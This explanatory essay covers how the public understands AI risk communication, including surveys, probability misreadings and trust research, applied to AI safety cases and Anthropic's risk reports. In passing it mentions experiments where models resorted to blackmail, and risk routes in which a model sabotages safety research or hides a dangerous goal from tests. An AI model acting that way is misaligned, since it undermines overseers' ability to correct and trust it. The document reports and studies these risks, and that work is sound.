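The review found over 100 papers that had used the mental models approach by February 2014, but only 12 went on to write and test a message. All 12 reported some benefit, most often better knowledge. The review's summary describes all of them as tests against a control, but according to the full text only eight compared the message with another text or with no message. Of the other four, two compared different formats of the new message, one compared readers' scores with what guessing would produce, and one tested the same people before and after reading.

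Only five studies assigned people at random, and one of those five compared only formats. The other four provide the best evidence.

| Subject | What the other groups received | Difference in knowledge | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radon | The official brochure, or an unrelated task | New brochures did better | More favourable comments |
| Mobile phone masts | A newspaper article, or a text about a Swiss abbey | New booklet did better | More decisions based on evidence |
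| Sexually transmitted disease | A book or a brochure | No significant difference | Fewer infections after the new video |
| Contraception | Another brochure | No significant difference | No significant difference in attitudes or intentions |

The radon study is therefore the only one of the four in which readers of a new brochure learned more than readers of an existing brochure on the same subject. The result for sexually transmitted disease is more striking, because the researchers used clinical tests as well as asking the girls about their behaviour. Girls in the comparison groups were twice as likely to be diagnosed as those who saw the new video. But the comparison groups had a book or a brochure, so the advantage may have come from the video format rather than the research into what girls believed.

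*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* lists other weaknesses. Only four of the 12 studies tested the message on the people it was meant for. Studies with disappointing results may not have been published, and few papers explained how the competing message was written, so it is unclear whether a quicker method would have done as well. An original developer of the approach took part in seven of the studies, although those seven had no more favourable results than the rest.

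There is a stronger case for asking people what they believe than for claiming that messages based on their answers beat good alternatives. The radon interviews, for example, revealed an error that the EPA could have corrected in any format.

In a study of nuclear power sources in spacecraft, readers of a new brochure learned more than the comparison groups, but the groups' attitudes to the technology did not differ significantly. If the aim of explaining AI risk is informed trust, a message can succeed without making anyone more favourable to the technology, though a company hoping to win people over might count it as a failure.

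### What people expect AI tests to achieve

None of the 12 messages was about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how people without technical training regard AI testing. Between January and May 2026, the researchers questioned US residents with no computer science background before and after each person read a packet of articles. The results cover the 815 people who passed a check that they had read the articles properly.

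Before the reading, participants rated how far testing an AI system can eliminate flaws, prevent people from hacking it, and prevent it from harming people. They could choose from five answers between "not at all" and "to a very large extent", or say that they were unsure. In the appendix, the averages for the five groups range from 2.07 to 2.33. The table has no scoring key, but the averages fit a scale from 0 to 4, which would put the typical answer just above "to a moderate extent". On a scale from 1 to 5, it would be closer to "to a small extent".

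An average can hide a split between people who expect a lot from tests and people who expect nothing. It also leaves out their reasons. One person might choose "to a moderate extent" because she thinks testers can't try everything, and another because he thinks companies ignore the results, so they would need different explanations.

Ninety-seven of the participants read alarming material: extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on experiments in which models resorted to blackmail. Their confidence in testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 37. This means the data are about 37 times as likely if the reading changed people's confidence as if it did not, given the researchers' assumptions about how large a change might be.

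The questions asked after the reading covered harmful uses, false statements and unexpected outcomes. They differed from those asked before it, so part of any change could come from the questions. The other four groups read neutral articles and answered the same two sets of questions, so they provide a check. Their averages rose by 0.13 to 0.27. Readers of the alarming material ended up about half a step lower on the scale than these groups, which suggests that the change of questions made the fall look smaller than it was.

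It is harder to judge whether this response was sensible. The blackmail experiments were tests that uncovered dangerous behaviour, so they could have given a reader a higher opinion of testing. Another reader could reasonably have concluded that models in everyday use may behave in ways their developers haven't found. The study didn't ask people to explain their answers.

The experiment mainly tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes people's views. Two groups read about language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two read about the systems that recommend films or products. In each pair, only one group's text used human-like terms. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little difference. The combined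 results on confidence in testing were about eight times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one.

A writer explaining an AI risk in a single leaflet should therefore worry more about the content than about whether to say that a model "thinks" or "processes". Hou and colleagues caution that human-like language might still have an effect over months or years. Their participants were also younger than the general public, with 61 per cent aged 18 to 39.

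### The pictures behind the answers

Metaphors give a better idea of how people imagine AI. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and give a reason. They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024, then sorted most of them into 20 groups with software and by hand.

People most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent), a search engine (9 per cent), an assistant (8 per cent) or a robot (8 per cent). Four per cent compared it to a child, 2 per cent to an animal and 0.5 per cent to a thief. Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34 per cent more common. The metaphors also became 41 per cent warmer, measured by how close their wording was to words for friendliness and kindness, while a similar score for competence fell by 8 per cent.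 People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less.

These metaphors could lead people to interpret the same test result differently. Someone who thinks of AI as a calculator may expect one round of tests to settle whether it is safe, because a calculator that adds correctly today will do so tomorrow. Someone who thinks of it as a search engine may blame a harmful answer on a bad website. One participant, who compared AI to a gentle dog that "may suddenly bite", may find it easier to accept that a well-behaved system could still do harm. But these links are guesses, because Cheng and colleagues asked how AI works, not how anyone checks that it is safe. The answers are also more than two years old, and many people have since had far more experience of AI.

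### Why worry is a poor measure of understanding

Polls usually ask how worried people are or whether they want the government to act. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, 70 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. Neither figure shows which group knew more about AI. A voter might agree because of an article about biological weapons, a film about robots, or a feeling that it sounds irresponsible to disagree.

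Experts disagree about the risk, so they can't provide a correct level of worry to compare with the public's. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but some researchers gave far higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows how quickly people's answers about AI risk can change. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and questions from the audience. Before and after the event, the organisers asked people how likely AI was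 to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered both times. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and 61 per cent chose the same range again. People new to the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised theirs and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. People also became more confident in their answers, with the largest increase among newcomers.

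Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. The survey can't show whether people understood the arguments, because it had no questions about the arguments. Someone who followed every step and someone who simply found the speaker convincing could have given the same two answers. The audience had also chosen to attend, the survey had no comparison group, and one of the researchers was the speaker whose argument was being discussed.

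A reassuring talk by an AI company might lower people's risk estimates and raise their confidence as easily as an informative one. To find out whether people's trust was informed, researchers would have to ask what they believed about the causes of the risk and the safeguards after the talk, and whether they would change their minds if the evidence were weaker.

### An interview guide for an AI safety case

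Open interviews could show how people think a test leads to a claim that an AI system is safe, which neither the surveys nor the metaphors reveal. *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) discusses adapting the approach to public decisions about emerging technologies, and a team could adapt it to safety cases too. The questions below are for parents at the school with the homework chatbot.

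1. What comes to mind when you think about pupils using an AI chatbot for homework?
2. How do you imagine the chatbot comes up with its answers?
3. Could a child come to any harm by using it? How would that happen?
4. Is there anything that would prevent that or make it less likely?
5. The supplier says it has tested the chatbot for safety. What do you imagine the testers did?
6. What would you conclude if the tests went well? What if they went badly?
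7. Is there anything that tests like these couldn't tell you?
8. Who do you think decides whether the chatbot is safe enough for a school?
9. If the supplier had written a "safety case", what would you expect to find in it?
10. Do you think the chatbot will stay the same over the school year?
11. What would you want to know before deciding whether your child should use it?

The interviewer should follow each answer with a neutral request such as "Can you tell me more about that?" The order of the questions matters because the later ones reveal information. A parent who hears about tests at the start may mention them as a safeguard without having thought of them before. Question 10 comes near the end because it implies that the chatbot might change. Question 9 checks how people understand the term "safety case", which some may take to mean a legal case or a protective cover for a tablet.

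The beliefs in the next table are hypotheses. Some come from the metaphors and others from the gaps in the supplier's argument. Interviews may show that few parents hold them.

| Belief that parents may hold | What it could lead them to conclude | What the supplier knows |
|---|---|---|
| The testers tried everything a child could type | The chatbot will never give a harmful answer | Adults wrote 2,000 requests, and the chatbot complied with three |
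| The company repairs every fault it finds | The three failures no longer matter | Further training can make a failure rarer without ruling it out |
| A chatbot that passes stays safe, like a calculator | There is no need to ask about updates | The results apply to the model that the supplier tested |
| A government inspector ran the tests | The supplier had no influence over the result | The supplier's own testers ran them |
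| The chatbot refuses because it lacks the information | No rewording could produce a harmful answer | A model can contain information that it normally refuses to give |
| A chatbot that is safe at school is safe anywhere | A child can use it alone at night | The safety case covers lessons with a teacher in the room |
| Nobody understands AI, so tests are worthless | Strong and weak evidence deserve the same distrust | Tests can show how often particular failures occur under set conditions |

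The last belief is included because a team that looks only for excessive trust will miss excessive distrust. Parents who dismiss every test can't tell a careful supplier from a careless one.

After 10 to 15 interviews, the team would turn the beliefs it had found into a questionnaire for several hundred parents. It could use the five answers from the radon study and ask, for example, whether "an update could make the chatbot less safe than it was in the tests" is true. It would then give priority to errors that are common and likely to change a decision. If most parents thought that the tests still applied after an update, the summary should explain that they may not, because parents could then ask the school to insist on new tests. A mistake about how the chatbot forms its sentences might be even more common, but correcting it would probably not change what any parent does.

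## How people misread probabilities and ratings

A parent who understands how a supplier tests its chatbot can still misread the result. She may think "very low" means one chance in ten when the supplier meant one in a million, or think "1 per cent" refers to pupils when the supplier meant requests. Most experiments on such errors concern weather, climate and medicine, where experts have given the public probabilities for decades.

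### Rating words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives fixed meanings to the words it uses for probability. "Very unlikely", for example, means a probability below 10 per cent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand these words as intended. They recruited 223 people through a University of Illinois newsletter and showed them 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the intended probability, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

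One group saw only the sentences. A second could also open the panel's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a percentage range beside the word in every sentence, either the panel's full range or a narrower one.

| Term | The panel's meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
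| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numbers, the typical reader put "very unlikely" at one chance in three, the same as "unlikely". The table of definitions made almost no difference to how people read "very unlikely". Among people who could open the table, 52 per cent gave a range entirely above 10 per cent, compared with 51 per cent of those who had no table. Readers also differed widely, and a quarter put "very likely" below 70 per cent. Adding numbers to the sentences reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside the panel's definitions from 53 to 41 per cent.

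The experiment had two weaknesses. The first 79 people could only join the groups without numbers, so assignment was not fully random. The researchers also rewrote some sentences to balance the terms, which created double negatives such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". These may have confused people, although the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

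Later research supports the main finding. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* describes a study of 10,000 people in 24 countries, in which 27 per cent read the terms as the panel intended, rising to 40 per cent when they also saw numbers. Fordham University reports that numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Some of the remaining errors may be disagreements. David Budescu, who led the research, told Verma, Howgego and Padma that some people may be unable to suppress their own views when asked what the authors meant.

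Anthropic gives no numerical range for ratings such as "very low but not negligible" in the table at the front of its February report or in the overall assessments behind it. Elsewhere in the report, it calls one chain of events "highly unlikely", certain attacks "rare" and another threat "unlikely, though not implausible", without saying how these terms rank. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a separate document on the same model, argues in its opening paragraph that the model does not pose "a significant risk" and that the risk is "not negligible". Both can be true, but readers have to guess how much risk lies between "significant" and "negligible".

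If people read "very low" as the Illinois participants read "very unlikely", many would put the risk between one in six and one in three, surely far more than Anthropic means. They might also see no difference between "very low" and "low", and so miss that the company raised a related rating from one to the other in August. The experiment can only suggest the direction of the error, because "very low risk" is a different phrase and may make people think of a harm's severity as well as its probability. Earlier research cited by Budescu and colleagues found that severity affects how people read probability words.

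Readers tend to interpret probability words as closer to 50% than the writer meant. This weakens warnings in climate reports, where "very likely" sounds less certain than intended, but it can make the danger seem greater in an AI safety case. Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely" to be able to hide a dangerous goal from Anthropic's tests, and a reader who takes this to mean one chance in three will think the tests could easily have missed such a goal.

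### A percentage of what?

A number can be as ambiguous as a word if readers don't know what it refers to. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who told patients they had a 30 to 50 per cent chance of a sexual problem if they took the antidepressant Prozac. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of their sexual encounters.

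A probability's reference class is the set of things it counts. To find out which one people assume, researchers asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Participants chose between rain for 30 per cent of the time, in 30 per cent of the region, or on 30 per cent of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of people in New York chose the last answer, which is correct, but only between a fifth and a third did in each European city, where the most popular answer was 30 per cent of the time. When people explained the forecast in their own words, some thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and one woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

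Other researchers have found the same error. In *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig put the question to a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany in 2017. 23 per cent chose the right answer, and 47 per cent thought the forecast referred to part of the area. Of 144 experts at the national weather service, 77 per cent were right. In *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, Juanchich and Sirota (2016) found that most of the 1,337 people they studied in Britain and the United States also misread such forecasts.

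Researchers disagree about how common the error is. According to *Not as gloomy as we thought*, some people reject the right answer because "days like tomorrow" is such an odd phrase. When 92 Americans rated it, a third called it absolutely incomprehensible. Another 114 people saw the answer reworded to refer to 30 per cent of "the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", the computer simulations that meteorologists run. Leaving aside people who wrote their own answer, 67 per cent chose it, compared with 53 per cent who chose the older wording in an earlier study. But some of them may have been right by accident, because 29 per cent of people in a pilot study thought the new wording referred to forecasters rather than simulations.

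Suppose the company with the poisoning chatbot has a million users and announces that "1 per cent of attacks succeed". It receives about 100,000 attacks a month.

| What a reader thinks the 1 per cent counts | What the reader would conclude |
|---|---|
| Attempts, as the company intends | About 1,000 attempts succeed each month |
| Users | About 10,000 people obtain prohibited help |
| Days | The chatbot is vulnerable on three or four days a year |
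| Attackers | 99 out of 100 attackers fail, however often they try |

The last reading could be badly wrong. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic's February report repeats an earlier estimate that highly effective methods of getting past its weapons safeguards, which work across the whole subject, would be available to anyone online for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". A reader might take this to mean that 10 to 20 per cent of attacks succeed, but the figure counts the days on which such methods are available. Anthropic thinks that short periods of access matter less because an untrained person would need help over weeks or months. It acknowledges that it can't be confident of this, since somebody might get a detailed plan in a single session.

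Misreading the reference class doesn't always change what people do. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked at what probability of rain people would take an umbrella. The average answer was 56 per cent among those who understood the forecast, 54 per cent among those who thought it referred to time, and 51 per cent among those who thought it referred to region. But a parent deciding whether to worry about her child might behave differently if she thought 1 per cent referred to children rather than to test requests.

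### The chance of which event?

People may also be unsure what event is being forecast. *Misinterpretations of precipitation probability forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) reports on 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, who answered questions about rain forecasts. They often misunderstood the event, and about equally often whether or not the forecast included a probability, so removing the number would not have solved the problem.

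Anthropic's sabotage rating describes the risk of catastrophic outcomes that its model's own misbehaviour has substantially helped to cause. The company assesses eight routes, all of which end before the catastrophe itself. For example, a model might corrupt AI safety research, and people might then rely on a faulty safeguard years later. Anthropic says it prioritises kinds of sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, for example by at least half.

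The following invented figures show how far apart the possible readings are. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years without any sabotage by this model. Sabotage would raise it by half, to 3 per cent, and the chance that the model commits such sabotage is one in 1,000. A reader could take "very low" to refer to any of three things:

- The chance of the sabotage, which is one in 1,000.
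- The chance of catastrophe that the model adds, which is one in 1,000 multiplied by one percentage point, or one in 100,000.
- The chance of an AI catastrophe from any cause, which is still about 2 per cent, or one in 50.

The second is closest to what Anthropic rates. Someone who assumes the third could conclude that the company thinks AI in general is almost certainly safe, which it has not claimed.

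The February report makes this confusion easier because Anthropic gives the same rating, "very low", to the risk its own systems add and to the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. That condition may be false. If a rival has an equally capable model and weaker safeguards, the industry-wide risk could be much higher. A headline such as "AI catastrophe risk very low, says Anthropic" would leave out that the first rating covers only Anthropic's own models and that the second depends on other developers being similar.

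### Relative and absolute risk

If a danger rises from one in a million to two in a million, the risk has doubled in relative terms but grown by only one in a million in absolute terms. People often respond more strongly to the relative figure. Malenka, Baron and colleagues (1993), in *The framing effect of relative and absolute risk*, asked 470 patients to imagine a serious disease and choose between two equally effective drugs. The drug whose benefit was described in relative terms was chosen by 57 per cent, and the one described in absolute terms by 15 per cent. The others had no preference or couldn't decide.

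A percentage change given without the starting number can make an AI danger seem larger or a safeguard seem more useful. A company might advertise that its filter "stops 90 per cent of harmful answers". That could mean a fall from 1,000 a month to 100, or from ten to one. The filter works equally well in both cases, but in the first the chatbot still gives 100 harmful answers a month.

A harder example is Anthropic's biological weapons trial, in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, with its safeguards removed. Consultants at Deloitte marked the plans. The internet group scored an average of 25 per cent and the Claude group 63 per cent, which Anthropic reports as an "uplift" of 2.53 times.

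The trial of Claude measured marks for written plans, not successful weapons, and every participant made critical errors. Its results therefore don't show that Claude makes people "two and a half times more likely to build a biological weapon", as a newspaper might report. Anthropic says it is hard to tell from such results how much Claude would help a real attacker. Even if the model did multiply someone's chance of success by 2.5, the absolute increase would depend on the starting point. A chance of one in a million would rise to 2.5 in a million, and a chance of one in 100 to 2.5 in 100.

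A small absolute increase in risk can still matter if the harm is large enough or many people try to cause it. An honest summary needs to give the relative change, the starting risk and the size of the harm, because readers can't work out any of these from the others.

### Different denominators

In *When a 12.86% Mortality is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Yamagishi asked people to rate how risky various causes of death were. They rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 of every 10,000 people than when they read 24.14 of every 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high. They seem to have paid more attention to the number of deaths than to the size of the group.

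An AI company could make its record look better, without saying anything false, by reporting its failures out of a smaller number of requests. If one company reported harmful answers to "500 of a million requests" and another reported "one in 1,000", the first might sound worse even though its failure rate is half the second's.

Evidence about the form "1 in X" is more mixed. Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011) found that people judged a chance of "1 in 12" to be greater than one of "10 in 120", and recommended that doctors avoid "1 in X". *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) reports five repeats of the experiment, three of which found no significant difference. Combined with the earlier results, the repeats showed a real effect, but a smaller one than the first study had suggested.

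The "1 in X" form also makes comparisons awkward because a larger X means a smaller risk. If a chatbot's failure rate changes from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, it quadruples, but someone glancing at the figures could think it has fallen to a quarter of its old level.

### Small chances that repeat

A monthly failure risk of 0.1 per cent adds up for as long as people use the system, even though it sounds trivial. If the chance is the same every month and one month has no effect on the next, the chance of getting through 60 months without a failure is 0.999⁶⁰, or 94.2 per cent. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 5.8 per cent over five years and 11.3 per cent over ten.

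In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) told some people that the chance of dying in a car accident was about one in 3.5 million per trip. They told others that the chance was roughly one in 100 over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips. People who saw the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts, although both sets of figures described the same danger. The researchers measured attitudes and intentions, so the experiment can't show that anyone wore a seat belt more often.

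A school might read that its chatbot has "a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious safeguard failure each month" and dismiss the risk. If it plans to use the chatbot for five years, the 5.8 per cent chance of at least one failure over that period is more relevant. A local authority with 100 such schools should expect about six of them to have at least one failure in that time.

But a writer shouldn't multiply every small probability in this way. Suppose experts think there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a model has a hidden dangerous goal. The model either has the goal or it doesn't, so that chance doesn't grow every month. The chance that the model has the goal and acts on it may grow with time, but it can't exceed 0.1 per cent if the experts are right. Updates complicate this, since each new model could bring a new flaw or remove an old one.

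Anthropic's ratings don't specify a time period, so readers can't work out how the risk adds up over several years. If "very low" meant 0.1 per cent for each six-month reporting period, the risk over five years would be about 1 per cent. If it meant 0.1 per cent per month, the five-year risk would be nearly 6 per cent.

### "No evidence of harm"

Failing to find a danger is strong evidence of safety only if the search would probably have found one if it existed. People take account of how hard someone has looked, at least in simple cases. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Argument from Ignorance*, asked people to judge conversations about whether a drug had side effects. Participants found the claim that it had none more convincing after 50 experiments showed no side effects than after only one did.

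Public statements often omit the information readers need to make this judgement. Anthropic pays outside firms to search the internet, including its hidden parts, for methods that defeat its weapons safeguards. By February 2026 the firms had found none of the most worrying kind in private spaces. Anthropic adds that it is hard to tell whether there were none to find or the firms had failed to get into the right places. A summary that shortened this to "no evidence that criminals can bypass the safeguards" would leave out the second explanation.

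Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody is secretly selling such a method. If a search would detect a real seller 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 5 per cent. If it would detect one only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent. People who are told just that the search found nothing can't work out how far to lower their own estimate.

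The opposite mistake is to treat every clean result as worthless because "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". In the example, the better search cut the risk by three-quarters. A reader with informed trust would want to know how likely each search was to find a problem if one existed, and would give more weight to the result of the better search.

The same section of Anthropic's report shows how a search can miss a problem in the company's own systems. In a footnote, the company says it expects periods when its filters are down to be rare, but by then the gap in the filters on contractors' conversations had lasted about nine months.

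### "Safe" as yes or no

A sentence such as "the chatbot is safe" gives no probability, and people may treat it as a guarantee. Psychologist Susan Joslyn similarly notes in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) that a forecast of 53 degrees implies certainty, though the forecaster may think anything from 49 to a few degrees above 53 is possible. People who pass on a forecast can also remove its uncertainty. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists turn percentages into statements that it will or won't rain.

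In the German survey, Fleischhut and colleagues tested how much uncertainty people read into a forecast that doesn't mention any. They asked people to imagine ten summer days on which forecasters predicted a thunderstorm in their area for the next afternoon, and to say how many times no storm would follow. The correct answer was about eight. The median answer was four, so people typically expected some false alarms but too few, and only 13 per cent came within one day of the true figure. Most of the experts also expected too few false alarms.

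Someone who hears that an AI model "passed its safety tests" faces the same difficulty. Companies usually set a threshold for a test, and a small difference can turn a pass into a fail. In the biological weapons trial, the measured uplift of 2.53 times was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stronger safeguards. But the company gave a margin of 13 percentage points either side of the Claude group's score. If the internet group's score was exact, the uplift could have been between 2.0 and 3.0, a range that includes the threshold.

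Anthropic considered the result alongside other tests, decided that it could no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and applied them. Saying publicly that the model had "passed" the trial would have been correct but would have suggested more confidence in the model's safety than the company had.

### Numeracy and prior attitudes

Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, protects people from some of these errors. Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and Decision Making*, offered people a prize for drawing a coloured jelly bean from one of two bowls. One bowl had nine coloured beans out of 100, and the other had one out of ten. A third of the less numerate participants and 5 per cent of the more numerate chose the first bowl, which gave them a worse chance of winning. The study was small. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, however, found that the "1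 in X" effect was no weaker among more numerate people.

Skill at arithmetic doesn't help readers work out what "1 per cent" is a percentage of if the writer hasn't said. Experience with the format doesn't help much either. In the five-city study, people who had lived with rain probabilities for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to understand them, with a correlation of 0.2.

The evidence on attitudes is less consistent. In 2009, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic link between people's views on climate change and how they read the panel's terms. A later, larger American survey by the same group found that readings varied with people's ideology and beliefs about the climate. Adding numbers helped people on all sides but didn't remove the differences between individuals.

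Prior attitudes may affect how people read AI risk ratings more than how they read weather forecasts, because hardly anyone can check AI ratings against experience. People who hear a rain forecast find out the next day whether it rained, but they get no such feedback on a "very low" risk of catastrophe. Someone who already distrusts AI companies could read that phrase as an evasion, while an enthusiast could read it as zero risk.

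None of these experiments used a sentence about AI risk. People would probably make the same errors with arithmetic and missing reference classes, since those errors don't depend on the subject. It is less clear how they would read the rating words. The lowest category in the Illinois experiment covered everything below 10 per cent, whereas an AI developer might use "very low" for a chance thousands of times smaller. The experiment also didn't include a phrase like "not negligible", which could draw attention back to the danger just after "very low" had played it down.

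## What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Including ranges, clear reference classes and reasons for doubt would prevent many of these misreadings, but it might also make people trust a statement less. Writers who aim to inform rather than persuade can't leave out a claim's weak points, so they have to accept that some readers will trust the claim less or reject the product.

Many specialists expect openness about uncertainty to backfire. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) cites a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine warning that people dislike uncertainty and may blame it on poor science. It also quotes Osman and colleagues, who argued that the drive for openness about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good".

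### Trustworthiness before trust

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else, so she thinks it is a mistake to aim for more trust. The clients of Bernard Madoff, an American financier who ran a huge fraud, trusted him too much, and a campaign to raise trust in financiers would have made things worse.

O'Neill would judge whether someone is trustworthy by asking whether they are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She might trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Likewise, a parent might trust the supplier of the homework chatbot to write good software but not to judge its own tests. People can't express that distinction when a poll asks only "Do you trust AI companies?"

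In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture to auditors, O'Neill adds that untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy. They can sound as friendly and confident as anyone else, so the public needs evidence it can use. Official reports often fail to provide it because they are too long and technical. School league tables are easier to read, but only because they treat exam grades in every subject as equivalent. A safety case can have both problems if it comes as a hundred pages that the public won't read and a one-line rating that hides the assumptions.

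O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions. This policy makes the shop vulnerable to her, which she considers very good evidence that it is trustworthy. A chatbot supplier could similarly let a school cancel its contract for free if outside testers find more failures than the supplier reported. Unlike a friendlier leaflet, that promise would cost a careless supplier far more than a careful one.

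According to a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." No safety case can guarantee safety, so readers always have to take part of the case on trust. Even well-informed people will sometimes trust the wrong supplier.

### When persuasion may be justified

Mistrust can also be misplaced. O'Neill gives the example of some parents in Britain and Germany who refused the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella because they wrongly believed it was more dangerous than measles. Their refusal put their own and other people's children at risk. When alarm does harm, a health authority has a reason to persuade people as well as inform them.

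*Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* accepts this reasoning only if the authorities have good grounds for thinking that they know which problems matter, what people want and what is best for them. Seat belt campaigns meet these conditions in many countries. But where there is important uncertainty or disagreement, a lack of openness can hold back research and keep harmful practices going.

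Suppose a hospital uses AI to find tumours that its doctors miss, and a news story about a rare failure frightens patients away from their scans. If the hospital has good evidence that the scans save lives, it could reasonably urge patients to have them. An AI company has much less justification for trying to persuade people that its residual risk is low. Experts disagree about the size of the most severe risks, people differ in how much risk they would accept, and the company makes money if the public feels reassured.

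### Ranges cost less trust than vague words

Van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

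Trust in the number averaged 4.31 among people who saw the range and 4.52 among those who saw only the single figure, a difference that was not significant. The vague sentence reduced trust to 3.51. Later experiments used other formats and a more divisive subject, migration from the EU. People who disliked immigration trusted the migration figures less to begin with, but reacted to the added uncertainty much as everyone else did.

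The researchers then combined the four experiments. They measured each effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Researchers often call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| What readers saw besides the figure | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
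| A sentence about uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.55 means that 71 per cent of the readers who saw no uncertainty trusted the number more than the typical reader of the vague sentence did. For the range, the figure is 56 per cent, and 50 per cent would mean no difference.

The team also ran a trial on the BBC News website in October 2019. Visitors saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who read that the rate was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered it less certain than those who saw only 3.9 per cent, but they did not trust the figure, the statisticians or the journalist measurably less. However, respondents had chosen to take part, and they already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of seven on average. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues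 (2023) found much the same for COVID-19 statistics in a later experiment with 10,519 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

These results should reassure anyone who fears that admitting uncertainty will ruin their reputation, but they don't show that people understood the uncertainty. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the width of the range for some readers and doubled it for others. People rated the number as about equally uncertain whatever the width. They trusted it slightly more with the narrowest range than with the original, but trust with the widest range didn't differ significantly from either. The researchers suggest that, without context, readers may not have known whether a range was wide or narrow.

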